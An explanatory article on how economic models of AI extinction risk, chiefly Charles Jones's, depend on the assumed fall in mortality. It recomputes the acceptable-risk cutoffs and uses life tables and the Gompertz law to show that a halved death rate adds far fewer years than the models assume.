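# How much AI risk models assume advanced AI will reduce mortality

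## Death rates, life expectancy and the extinction risk a model will accept

Economists and philosophers have built models to judge whether humanity should deploy AI systems far more capable than people. They weigh the chance that such systems kill everyone against the benefits if they do not, one of which is longer life. An AI that sped up medical research might lead to cures for cancer and heart disease, or slow aging, and fewer people would then die each year. Modellers choose how large a fall in the death rate to assume.

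Assumptions about how much AI will reduce mortality differ widely. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considered a world in which AI halves the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, forecast another doubling of life expectancy, to 150 years, though not as part of a formal model. Tom's Guide reported the forecast in *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*.

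In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones explained that halving mortality raises the extinction risk people would accept from 4% to 25% or more. Understanding where these percentages come from requires some demography and one piece of arithmetic.

### Death rates

A death rate, also called a mortality rate or hazard, is the chance of dying within a year. It can describe a person of a given age or a whole population. Statisticians estimate it by dividing the deaths in a year by the population around the middle of that year. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) uses the population on July 1.

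Death rates depend more on age than on almost anything else. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives provisional 2025 rates of 14.0 deaths per 100,000 American children aged 5 to 14 and 12,787.5 per 100,000 Americans aged 85 and over, which is roughly 900 times as high.

A death rate differs slightly from a probability of dying, because people who die in March are no longer at risk in April. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2017) gives the usual conversion, in which a death rate m, held steady for a year, produces a probability of dying of 1 − e^(−m). At a rate of 1% a year, the probability is 0.995%, a negligible difference. At 14% it is 13.1%, so the difference starts to matter only at very old ages.

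The simplest figure for a whole country is the **crude death rate**, which is the year's deaths divided by the total population. It is also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how old the population is. INED's *All countries*, a table of United Nations estimates for 2026 from the French demographic institute, gives a crude rate of 11.4 per 1,000 people in Europe and 7.5 per 1,000 in Africa. Europe's rate is higher even though Europeans live longer (79.6 years on average, against 64.4), because 21.4% of its population is 65 or over, compared with 3.8% of Africa's.

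Demographers correct for differences in age mix with the **age-standardised death rate** (American agencies write "age-adjusted"), which weights each age group's death rate by that group's share of a standard population. Some 22,000 more people died in the United States in 2025 than in 2024, but the age-standardised rate fell by 4.6%, from 722.1 to 689.2 per 100,000, the lowest on record. Among people aged 75 to 84, deaths rose from 822,944 to 853,780 because there were more people of that age, while their death rate fell from 4,264.0 to 4,087.4 per 100,000. Ahmad and colleagues add that the population estimates for the two years rest on different methods, so the size of the fall may be slightly off.

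A forecast that AI will halve "the death rate" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which rate. AI could lower the chance of dying at every age, and the number of deaths could still rise for years as the population aged.

### From death rates to life expectancy

Life expectancy is the average number of years that people of a given age have left to live. Demographers calculate it from death rates with a life table.

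*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) calculates life expectancy by applying the 2024 death rates at each age to an imaginary 100,000 newborns. In the first year of life, 0.5531% of them die, or 553 infants, leaving 99,447. In the second year, 0.0401% of those die, or 40 more, and the calculation continues until nobody is left. Together the 100,000 live 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 years each.

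The original table has a row for every year of age. Grouping the rows into 20-year bands makes it small enough to check by hand.

| Age band | Alive at start | Chance of dying in the band | Deaths in the band | Years lived in the band | Average years left at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 100,000 | 1.1% | 1,050 | 1,985,315 | 79.0 |
| 20–40 | 98,950 | 2.5% | 2,522 | 1,958,204 | 59.7 |
| 40–60 | 96,428 | 8.1% | 7,833 | 1,867,009 | 41.0 |
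| 60–80 | 88,595 | 33.4% | 29,598 | 1,534,255 | 23.6 |
| 80 and over | 58,997 | 100% | 58,997 | 552,320 | 9.4 |

A 40-year-old can expect to live another 41.0 years, which is the total years lived in the last three rows (3,953,584) divided by the 96,428 people who reached 40. Nearly nine in ten of the deaths come after age 60.

The 79.0 years is a **period life expectancy**, the average length of life if today's death rates at each age never changed. But a baby born in 2024 will turn 70 in 2094 and face that year's death rates. **Cohort life expectancy** is the average length of life of people born in one year, counting later changes in death rates. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) explains the difference with a 65-year-old in 2020. The period figure uses the 2020 death rates for ages 65, 66, 67 and upwards, while the cohort figure uses the rate for age 65 in 2020, age 66 in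 2021, age 67 in 2022, and so on.

When death rates are falling, cohort life expectancy is higher than period life expectancy. In projections that start from 2020, the ONS puts cohort life expectancy at birth in England and Wales about seven to eight years above the period figure. The cohort figure involves guesswork, because most of the death rates in a newborn's cohort table lie in the future, and the ONS relies on expert judgement to choose how fast they will fall.

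Forecasts about AI and lifespan seldom specify whether they mean period or cohort life expectancy. If AI halved death rates in 2050, period life expectancy would stay the same until 2050 and then jump. Cohort life expectancy for children born today would already include the gain, provided that forecasters knew it was coming. A person deciding whether to accept a risk now cares about the cohort figure, because it measures the years that people already alive will get.

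### The 1/m shortcut

Modellers rarely use a full life table, and many instead assume that the death rate m is the same at all ages. The chance of still being alive after t years is then e^(−mt), and adding up that chance over all future years gives an average remaining life of 1/m. At a death rate of 1% a year, life expectancy is 1/0.01, or 100 years, and at 0.5% it is 200 years.

If one randomly chosen member of a 100-member club dies each year and is replaced by a newcomer, each place changes hands once a century on average, so the average membership lasts 100 years. Every member is equally likely to die, whatever their age, so someone who joined 90 years ago can expect another 100 years, the same as someone who joined yesterday.

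Real people's death rates climb steeply with age. An American aged 40 had a 0.219% chance of dying within the year in 2024, which the shortcut turns into 457 more years of life, compared with 41.0 in the life table. A constant death rate also gives the wrong spread of lifespans. At 1% a year, half of all people are dead by 69, but 37% live to 100 and about 14% to 200. Arias and colleagues found that 2.1% reach 100 under actual American death rates.

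Dividing one by a crude death rate doesn't usually give life expectancy either. Africa's rate of 7.5 per 1,000 would imply a life expectancy of 133 years and Europe's 11.4 per 1,000 would imply 88, even though life expectancy is higher in Europe. The calculation does work for a population whose size and death rates have stayed constant for generations, without migration, but hardly any real population meets that condition. If one did and had the life expectancy of 79 in the American table, its crude death rate would be 1/79, or about 12.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year.

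The shortcut is attractive but can mislead, because halving m always doubles life expectancy. This result follows from assuming a constant death rate, not from medical evidence.

### The risk cutoff

In these models, deploying advanced AI adds a one-time probability, usually written δ, that everyone dies. If that does not happen, AI may lower a person's chance of dying in every later year. Both are probabilities of death, so a modeller can compare them directly. Jones describes them as being "in the same units". Extra income is harder to weigh against extinction, because the modeller first has to decide how much more consumption is worth to people who already have plenty. A model of AI risk with no mortality figure therefore leaves out what may be the largest benefit.

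Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery. The operation carries a large immediate risk but could give the patient many more years, while refusing it leaves the patient with a small daily risk that adds up.

The **risk cutoff** is the highest one-time probability of human extinction at which a model still recommends deploying AI. The simplest version counts only expected years of life. Suppose a person can expect to live 40 more years without AI, which is Bostrom's round figure for the average person alive today and close to the American average at age 40. With AI, this person has a probability δ of dying immediately and a probability 1 − δ of living 80 more years, for an expectation of (1 − δ) × 80 years. That is more than 40 only if δ is below 50%, so the cutoff is 50%.

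For any other numbers, write L₀ for the years left without AI and L₁ for the years left if deployment goes well:

cutoff = 1 − L₀/L₁

Raising life expectancy from 40 years to 44 gives a cutoff of 9%, raising it to 60 gives 33%, and raising it to 160 gives 75%. If the death rate is constant, the cutoff is one minus the ratio of the new death rate to the old. Halving the death rate therefore gives a cutoff of 50%, the same as doubling life expectancy.

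Jones reaches 50% with a different argument. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years, and a planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of people not yet born. Doubling lifespans would double the total, so the planner would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it. Bostrom's calculation, by contrast, counts only the interests of people who already exist, which is known as a person-affecting view.

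But the 50% cutoff is sensitive to the person's age, their life expectancy without AI, and when the benefit arrives. If a successful AI gave every American 40 extra years, the cutoff would be about 40% for a 20-year-old, who has more years to lose, and 81% for an 80-year-old. If ordinary medical progress would have raised a person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 44 without AI, the cutoff for an AI that raises it to 80 years drops to 45%. If the person's death rate is a constant 2.5% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 40 years, and AI halves that rate 20 years after deployment instead of immediately, life expectancy after a successful deployment is about 64 years rather than 80, and the cutoff falls to 38%.

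There is also an ethical assumption in the arithmetic, and plenty of people would reject it. Markus Academy (2023), in a summary of a talk by Jones, spells it out: 10% of people dying is equivalent to a 10% chance of everyone dying. For one individual looking only at their own survival, the two are indeed the same. But in the first case the other 90% carry on, and have children, and in the second there may be nobody left. Jones concedes that many people feel the risks are not symmetric, and that taking this seriously could lower the cutoffs. No mortality statistic can settle that disagreement. Evidence can, however, bear on L₁, the years people would have if all went well, for which the main assumptions are these:

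| Assumption about mortality | Life expectancy that goes with it | Author and year |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate halved, from 1% to 0.5% a year | 200 years | Jones, 2023 |
| Constant death rate of a healthy 20-year-old | about 1,400 years | Bostrom, 2026 |
| Lifespan doubled | 150 years | Amodei, 2024 |
| No change, death rate stays at 1% a year | 100 years | Jones, 2023 |

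## The halved death rate in Charles Jones's model

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones calculates how large a chance of AI killing everyone people should accept if AI could also raise growth in living standards from 2% to 10% a year. For people whose desire for extra consumption falls quickly as they consume more, the answer is less than 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 25%. The working paper came out in November 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version about a year later.

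### The formula

Jones imagines a planner who adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in every future year:

U = ∫ e^(−ρt) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt, from today to infinity

N(t) is the population in year t, c(t) is consumption per person, and u(c(t)) is the wellbeing, or utility, one person gets from a year of that consumption. The discount rate ρ makes later years count for less. Population grows at a rate of b − m, the birth rate minus the death rate, and consumption per person grows at a rate g.

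Utility depends on consumption as follows:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The parameter γ is risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as consumption rises, so utility approaches a ceiling of ū. Death has a utility of zero.

Jones calculates the ceiling from how much people value being alive, using the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for the life of a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left. That comes to $250,000 for each year of life, or about six times the average American's consumption of $40,000. If today's consumption equals 1 and γ is 2, a year of life is worth the ceiling minus 1, so the ceiling has to be 7 for a year to be worth 6. Infinite wealth could then make a year of life only one-sixth better than it is now. At γ = 3 the ceiling is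 6.5, and infinite wealth would add only a twelfth.

With constant rates of growth, birth and death, the integral has a simple solution. For a starting population of 1 and starting consumption of 1, it is:

U(g, m) = ū/(ρ − b + m) − [1/(γ − 1)]/(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)

The first term is what total wellbeing would be if everybody lived at the ceiling from today onwards. The second is the shortfall from the ceiling. Economic growth shrinks the shortfall, which is already small, while a lower death rate increases the first term, which accounts for nearly all of the total.

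The planner accepts the one-time extinction risk δ if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI is larger than welfare without it, so the risk cutoff is:

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀)/U(g_ai, m_ai)

This has the same form as the earlier 1 − L₀/L₁, but with discounted wellbeing in place of years of life.

### From 4.9% to 29.0%

Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year and the death rate either stays at 1% or falls to 0.5%. He sets ρ − b, the discount rate minus the birth rate, at 1%.

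For γ = 2, welfare without AI is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI only speeds up growth, welfare is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/458.0 = 29.0%.

Jones also tried an economic singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite at once. His cutoffs for both cases are:

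| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, death rate 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Infinite consumption, death rate 1% | Infinite consumption, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the cutoff by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24 points. Most of the resulting cutoff doesn't depend on AI raising growth. With the death rate halved and growth left at 2%, the same formula gives a cutoff of 25.8%.

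Jones explains that lower mortality is measured in the same units as extinction risk, so the planner weighs lives against lives. Bounded utility limits the benefit of extra consumption, but it doesn't shrink the benefit of living longer. At γ = 2, an extra year of life adds 6 units of utility at today's average consumption and nearly 7 if AI makes people very rich.

Valuing a year of life at six years' consumption reflects an American average, and Jones points out that poorer people would take larger gambles to consume more. At γ = 2, his formula values a year of life at only two years' consumption for someone who consumes about $17,000 a year. That person's cutoff would be 11.8% for growth alone and 34.7% with the halved death rate. The growth-only cutoff is higher than the average American's, but halving the death rate still adds about 23 percentage points.

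The simplest calculation, which counted only years of life, gave a cutoff of 50% when life expectancy doubled. Jones's figure is much lower because he discounts future years. In his model, halving the death rate extends life expectancy from 100 years to 200, but many of the added years lie a century or more away. With ρ − b at 1%, the average life is worth 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years before the halving and 1/0.015 = 66.7 afterwards. This increase of a third gives a cutoff of 25%. Faster growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points of Jones's figure.

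The formula uses only the difference between ρ and b, so a difference of 1% gives the same result, 29.0%, under two different moral views. The planner could discount at 2% a year and include people not yet born, with a birth rate of 1%, or discount at 1% a year and count only people alive today, which makes the birth rate zero.

### The evidence for the halving

Jones cites no medical evidence for a halved death rate. He mentions that scientists already use AI for protein folding, drug discovery and reading medical images, and argues that an AI able to bring about 10% growth "would surely create innovations that also reduce mortality". He expects such innovations to be a large part of what AI offers because people value their lives more as they get richer, a theme of his earlier work with Robert Hall on health spending.

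This is a reason to expect some reduction, but it doesn't show how large. Jones chose one-half, a round number, to show how the model behaves, and he calls a life expectancy of 200 years "a large change". He says the paper's purpose is to learn what the answer depends on, not to say whether to shut AI down. Readers who quote the 25% as an estimate of acceptable risk are misreading an illustrative result.

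The 200 years also come from the 1/m shortcut. Halving death rates in a real population would add far fewer years.

### Smaller and later reductions

The formula works for any reduction in the death rate, so anyone who doubts the halving can put in a different number. The following figures are calculated from Jones's formula and are not results he reports. They use γ = 2, 10% growth with AI, and his values for everything else. Welfare without AI is 325 throughout.

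| Reduction in the death rate | Death rate with AI | Life expectancy in the model | Welfare with AI | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 100 years | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 111 years | 360.0 | 9.7% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 133 years | 391.5 | 17.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 200 years | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 627.4 | 48.2% |
| 100% | 0 | unlimited | 690.9 | 53.0% |

The cutoff rises almost linearly, by about 4.8 percentage points for each tenth of the original death rate that AI removes. Even with a 10% reduction in mortality, the planner will accept roughly twice the risk it would accept for growth alone.

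Abolishing death raises the cutoff only to 53%, because at a 1% discount rate an endless life is worth 100 discounted years, twice the 50 that people already have. A higher discount rate shrinks the benefit of longer lives, so raising ρ − b from 1% to 3% lowers the cutoff for a halved death rate from 29.0% to 17.8%.

Jones also assumes that the death rate halves on the day of deployment. New medicines take time to find, test and distribute, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) Jones argues that bottlenecks will delay the large gains from AI. If growth accelerates immediately but the death rate stays at 1% for 20 years before it halves, the first 20 years contribute 107.8 to welfare and all later years contribute 312.0, for a total of 419.8. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/419.8, or 22.6%. With a 40-year delay, the two periods contribute 184.5 and 209.6, the total is 394.1 and the cutoff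 is 17.5%.

If AI cuts the death rate by only 25%, and only after 20 years, the cutoff is 13.4%. That is less than half of Jones's 29.0% but well above the 4.9% for growth alone.

These delays weaken the case for AI less than they may seem to, because the planner also counts people born after the medicines arrive. A patient who dies in year 19 gains nothing if the death rate halves in year 20, but that patient's grandchildren benefit.

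### Future generations and the birth rate

In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts less risk if AI doesn't change mortality, but more if AI halves the death rate. Jones lowered ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which makes the birth rate slightly higher than the discount rate, and recalculated the cutoffs for infinite consumption. Without any change in mortality, the cutoffs fell from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% at γ = 3. With the death rate halved, they rose to 91.2% and 91.0%.

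A planner with these values would accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction to halve the death rate, because halving it makes the future worth about eleven times as much. The formula divides by ρ − b + m, which falls from 0.55% without AI to 0.05% with the death rate halved.

Most of that value comes from extra people rather than from each person's longer life. Jones holds the birth rate b constant as a share of the population, so when the death rate falls by half a percentage point, population growth rises by the same amount forever. After 500 years there are 12 times as many people as there would otherwise have been. A cure for heart disease seems unlikely to have this effect, because people who live longer don't keep having children at the same rate throughout their lives.

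Jones saw the difficulty and tried to show that it was unimportant, using the earlier example with constant births and fixed lifespans, where the cutoff is 50%. That supports his broader point, because a 50% chance of extinction is still enormous. But it is far below 91%, so the treatment of births does affect the cutoff.

Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarises and extends Jones's work for readers in the effective altruism movement, describes a version in which people discount their own later years at one rate and the planner discounts future generations at another. Suppose people discount their own lives at 1% a year, and AI brings infinite consumption and doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Houlden explains that the cutoff then approaches 25%. Each life in every generation is worth a third more in discounted terms, as in the earlier calculation,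 so giving future generations more weight won't push the cutoff towards 90% if births don't depend on the death rate.

That makes 25% a sturdier figure than 91%. It still assumes the doubled lifespan, but it doesn't need a population explosion as well.

But population growth can matter in its own right. Houlden added it to the simpler model in Jones's paper, in which a planner decides how many years to run a dangerous AI. Each percentage point of annual population growth offsets one percentage point of annual extinction risk. If running the AI carries a 1% chance of extinction each year but also makes the population grow by 0.4% a year, the planner treats the risk as 0.6%. If the population grows by 1% a year or more, the planner never has a reason to switch the AI off.

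*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author harsimony (2024), objected that an AI capable of doubling lifespans and creating infinite growth could surely change the birth rate too. harsimony therefore replaced births and deaths with a single population growth rate. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% increased the acceptable risk from 30% in the original model to 52%.

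harsimony did not regard this as good news for AI. If population growth is high enough, the formula recommends almost any risk, and a society that takes such gambles repeatedly will eventually lose one. Three gambles at Jones's cutoff of 29%, for example, would leave humanity with only a 36% chance of surviving them all.

The problem arises because Jones puts a ceiling on the value of consumption but none on the value of having more people. harsimony tried two ways of making additional people count for less. The acceptable risk was 36% when wellbeing depended on the logarithm of population, and 8% when it depended on population the way Jones's utility depends on consumption, with sharply diminishing returns.

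The range from 8% to 52% comes entirely from ethical assumptions about population, but the 8% may understate the value of better medicine. Because harsimony's model tracks only the size of the population, it treats one person who lives for 200 years the same as two who live for 100 years each, one after the other. It therefore cannot represent the view of someone who doubts that a crowded world is twice as good as a half-empty one but still thinks that doubling a person's life does that person a great deal of good.

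### Models with no health benefit

Other economists have studied the same gamble without crediting AI with any improvement in health. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how large a risk a planner would tolerate for the sake of growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In the version of April 2026, their preferred case has a risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but their table and their later discussion both have 0.28%.)

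This is about a hundredth of Jones's 29.0%, only partly because the health benefit is missing. With the same risk aversion, discounting and growth rates, and still no change in mortality, Jones's utility function would give a cutoff of about 16%. The rest of the gap arises because people are already close to the ceiling.

Jones infers the ceiling from the value people place on their lives. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this puts today's Americans a quarter of the way below it, which leaves some room for growth to help. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Working backwards from their results suggests that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. This puts people within half a percent of the ceiling, so growth can do almost nothing for them. If the 47,000 is a year's consumption in dollars, the minimum is one dollar a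 year. With a minimum of $500 a year, the same calculation would give a cutoff of about 6.4%.

Including health gains would raise the risk that Growiec and Prettner find tolerable much further. They show that a constant background risk of extinction acts like an addition to the discount rate, and an individual's risk of dying can be treated the same way. If one percentage point of their 3% discount rate represented people's own annual chance of dying, and AI halved that chance, the tolerable risk would rise from 0.28% to about 17%, with nothing else in their model changed.

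They do consider an AI that reduces background risk, and they call this equivalent to Jones's exercise. But the background risk in their model is the chance that humanity dies out from an asteroid, a pandemic or a nuclear war. They note that natural disasters alone would probably leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, so halving that risk is worth very little compared with the danger from AI. Jones's death rate covers the 1% of people who die every year of ordinary causes, which makes it thousands of times higher, even if reducing the two risks may look the same in an equation.

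Growiec and Prettner make a better argument against Jones in their discussion of risk preferences. They cite work suggesting that evolution should have made people more averse to risks that strike everyone at once than to equally likely risks that strike individuals separately. If that is right, a life lost to extinction should count for more than a life lost to cancer. This would lower Jones's cutoffs, though Growiec and Prettner don't say by how much.

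Houlden's calculations about pausing AI also leave out health. In one set, a six-month pause reduces the yearly extinction risk of running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause changes the value of the future by anywhere from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. It helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, but reported in August 2025 that the code had contained an error. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile for some additional settings.

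In all of these calculations, the only downside of waiting is that people get rich later. If AI would also halve the death rate, some people who could otherwise have lived would die during the pause, so pausing would be harder to justify.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones instead assumes that companies will develop AI regardless and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer. In his main case, there is a 1% chance of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade, even if society gives no weight to future generations.

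He then ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The main case includes no health benefit from AI. Jones values a life at the usual $10 million and describes this as conservative. He considers longer lives only as a possible reason to use a higher value (up to $15 million in the simulations) and in a variant that gives some weight to future generations.

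Here a lower death rate has the opposite effect from the one it had in Jones's earlier paper. If AI will give people longer lives, they have more to lose by dying before they can enjoy them, so it makes sense to spend more on safety. The best level of spending rises with the value placed on a life. It was 15.8% of GDP when Jones valued a life at $10 million, and 8.3% when he lowered that value to $5 million.

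A halved death rate supports accepting a large risk only if the only alternative is to give up AI. If the risk can be reduced first, it supports spending a great deal to do so.

### The halving in Jones's talks

Jones still presented the halved death rate in *AI and Economic Growth*, a September 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, but he called the medical assumption "very speculative" and 10% growth pretty speculative too. He said his own preferences had seemed to allow a risk of about half a percent, and he was surprised that they might allow 25% if AI halved mortality. He also called for a heavy tax on AI chips to slow development, even though this would delay a cure for cancer.

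Slides by Jones (2025) from that November still include the result. They mention cures for cancer and heart disease and list 25% as the risk that even a cautious person (γ = 3) would accept in exchange for a halved death rate.

Jones's 2026 slides don't include the halved death rate. In February, he went straight from describing the dangers of AI to asking how much to spend on reducing them, and suggested that $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of American GDP, would be easy to justify. At a Stanford reunion on May 1, he did the same, and added that the benefits of AI may arrive slowly while the harms come quickly. He doesn't explain the omission or withdraw the earlier result in either set of slides, and he still lists the 2024 paper as a source in both.

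## Halving death rates in a real population

Halving the death rate adds a hundred years to life expectancy in Jones's model only because the death rate in it does not vary with age. In a real population, halving the death rate at every age would add seven or eight years. With a gain of that size, his formula gives an acceptable extinction risk of about 9% instead of 29%.

### The Gompertz law

Among adults, the death rate rises by a nearly constant percentage with each year of age. The English actuary Benjamin Gompertz, in *On the Nature of the Function Expressive of the Law of Human Mortality*, published this regularity in 1825, along with a new way to value annuities and other payments that depend on how long someone lives. Demographers now write his law as:

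h(x) = a · e^(bx)

Here h(x) is the death rate at age x, a sets the overall level, and b is the rate of aging, or how fast the death rate climbs with age. The death rate doubles every ln 2/b years, so if b is 0.1, it doubles about every 6.9 years.

Modern estimates of b are close to 0.1. In *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, Goldstein and Lee (2020) found that b varies between countries around a central value of 0.10. The American figure is lower, at 0.086, but only because Americans die unusually often at younger ages, not because they have an advantage in old age. In *The Rhythm of Aging*, Patricio (2025) looked only at people over 80 in 12 countries and got typical values of 0.102 for men and 0.107 for women. In *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death*, Sorci and Faivre (2026) found that in 2020 death rates from cardiovascular disease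 and from cancer, the two biggest causes of death, both rose by about 10% per year of age in the rich countries they studied.

The law fits young people poorly. According to figures from Arias and colleagues, Americans' risk of dying within a year drops after infancy and doesn't return to a newborn's level until about age 55. Young adults also die more often than the law predicts, partly because accidents kill people of all ages. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (2025) fits the law to American men in the 2010s with a = 0.000058 and b = 0.085, which implies a death rate of 0.03% at age 20. A 20-year-old man's actual chance of dying was 0.10% in 2024. These errors have little effect on life expectancy in a rich country, because fewer than 4% of Americans die before they turn 40.

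### Halving every death rate

Suppose a population has b = 0.1 and a life expectancy of 80. Under the law, a is then about 0.000019, which gives a death rate of 0.10% at age 40 and 5.6% at age 80.

If AI halves every death rate, a becomes a/2 and b stays the same. The new death rate at age x is:

(a/2) · e^(bx) = a · e^(b(x − ln 2/b))

The right-hand side is the old death rate of someone (ln 2)/b years younger. With b = 0.1, that is 6.9 years younger, and life expectancy rises from 80 to 86.9. An 80-year-old's death rate falls from 5.6% to 2.8%, but it is back to 5.6% by age 87.

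Goldstein and Lee used the same equivalence in the other direction to explain the danger of Covid. If the virus killed a million Americans in three months, when 750,000 would normally die, the death rate would be 2.33 times as high as usual. Since ln 2.33 divided by 0.1 is 8.5, everyone would temporarily face the risk of death of someone 8.5 years older. They warn that the equivalence doesn't work for children, and probably not for the very old.

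Dividing every death rate by k adds ln k/b years, so each further gain in life expectancy requires a much larger cut:

| Cut in every death rate | Life expectancy if death rates rise with age (b = 0.1) | Life expectancy if the death rate is the same at all ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 81 | 89 |
| 25% | 83 | 107 |
| 50% | 87 | 160 |
| 90% | 103 | 800 |
| 99% | 126 | 8,000 |
| 99.97% | 160 | about 240,000 |

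Dividing the death rate at every age by about 3,000 would double life expectancy. A 100-year-old would then have a 14 in 100,000 chance of dying within the year, which is the current rate for American children aged 5 to 14.

### Halving the rate of aging

AI could instead lower b. If b falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and a doesn't change, life expectancy at birth rises from 80 to 146 years.

Halving b reduces mortality far more than halving the death rate at every age. It gives people the death rate that somebody half their age had before, so an 80-year-old's falls from 5.6% to 0.10%, a cut of 98%.

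*Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude* (2026) illustrates the difference with starting values suited to nematode worms (a = 0.002 and b = 0.2). Under the Gompertz law, cutting a to a quarter lengthens average life by 33%, while halving b lengthens it by 68%. As the title suggests, though, the long-lived worms spent more time decrepit, so a lower b in a population of worms doesn't prove that each worm is aging more slowly.

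In humans, past increases in life expectancy seem to have come from a decrease in a. The demographer James Vaupel suggested that people now start to age later but then age as fast as before. Patricio tested this hypothesis and, after allowing for wars and other shocks, found no trend in b from one generation to the next in any of the 12 countries, while the level of mortality fell. The method would have missed a slow trend, because it could only detect changes in b of at least 0.76% to 2.67% per successive cohort, depending on the country.

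The figure of 146 also applies only to people whose aging is slow from birth. For people who are already adults, suppose that their death rate stays where it is on the day the treatment arrives and climbs half as fast from then on. In the same population, they could expect to live this much longer:

| Age when AI's benefits arrive | Years left without AI | Years left if death rates halve | Years left if the rate of aging halves |
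|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 146.2 |
| 40 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| 80 | 8.6 | 12.6 | 11.0 |

An 80-year-old gains more from halved death rates than from halved aging, because slower aging doesn't lower the high death rate that person already has.

The simplest formula for the risk cutoff counts only years of life, so these figures are enough to calculate it. With halved death rates, the cutoff is 8% for a newborn, 14% for a 40-year-old and 32% for an 80-year-old. Halved aging reverses the order, with cutoffs of 45%, 40% and 22%. In Jones's model, where the death rate is constant, halving it would give all three people a cutoff of 50%.

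### A check against American death rates

The Gompertz law is an approximation, but anyone can check the result against a real life table. If death rates halve at every age, the share of people who survive to a given age becomes the square root of what it was. In the 2024 table by Arias and colleagues, 59.0% of Americans reach 80. The square root of 0.590 is 0.768, so 76.8% would reach 80 with halved death rates. The share reaching 100 would rise from 2.1% to 14.5%.

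Applying this to the whole table raises life expectancy from 79.0 to about 86.8 years. The gain of nearly eight years is slightly larger than in the example because b is lower in the United States, at 0.086, and ln 2 divided by 0.086 is 8.1.

Halving every American death rate would raise national life expectancy to about 87 years. Asian American women already had a life expectancy of 87.7 years in 2024, according to the same report.

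The demographer Nathan Keyfitz devised a convenient measure of what smaller cuts are worth, the **entropy of the life table**:

H = −∫ l(x) · ln l(x) dx / ∫ l(x) dx

Here l(x) is the share of people who survive to age x. A 1% cut in death rates at every age raises life expectancy by about H%. *Changes in life expectancy and life span equality during the COVID-19 epidemic* (2026), a study of Japan, expresses H more intuitively as the average number of years people lose at death, divided by life expectancy. The years lost are the years that survivors of the same age can still expect to live.

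Goldstein and Lee put H at about 0.15 in countries with low mortality. In the 2024 American life table, those who die lose 11.7 years on average, and dividing that by the life expectancy of 79.0 years also gives 0.15. A 1% cut in American death rates would therefore add about six weeks to life expectancy.

*Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* explains that H would be 0 if everyone died at the same age and 1 if death rates were equal at all ages. Jones's model assumes equal death rates at all ages, so a 1% cut in the death rate adds 1% to life expectancy. For small cuts, this assumption overstates the gain in life expectancy by a factor of six or seven.

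The shortcut with H is reliable only for small changes in death rates. For a 50% cut, it predicts a gain in United States life expectancy of 5.9 years, which is about two years too few.

### Death rates after age 105

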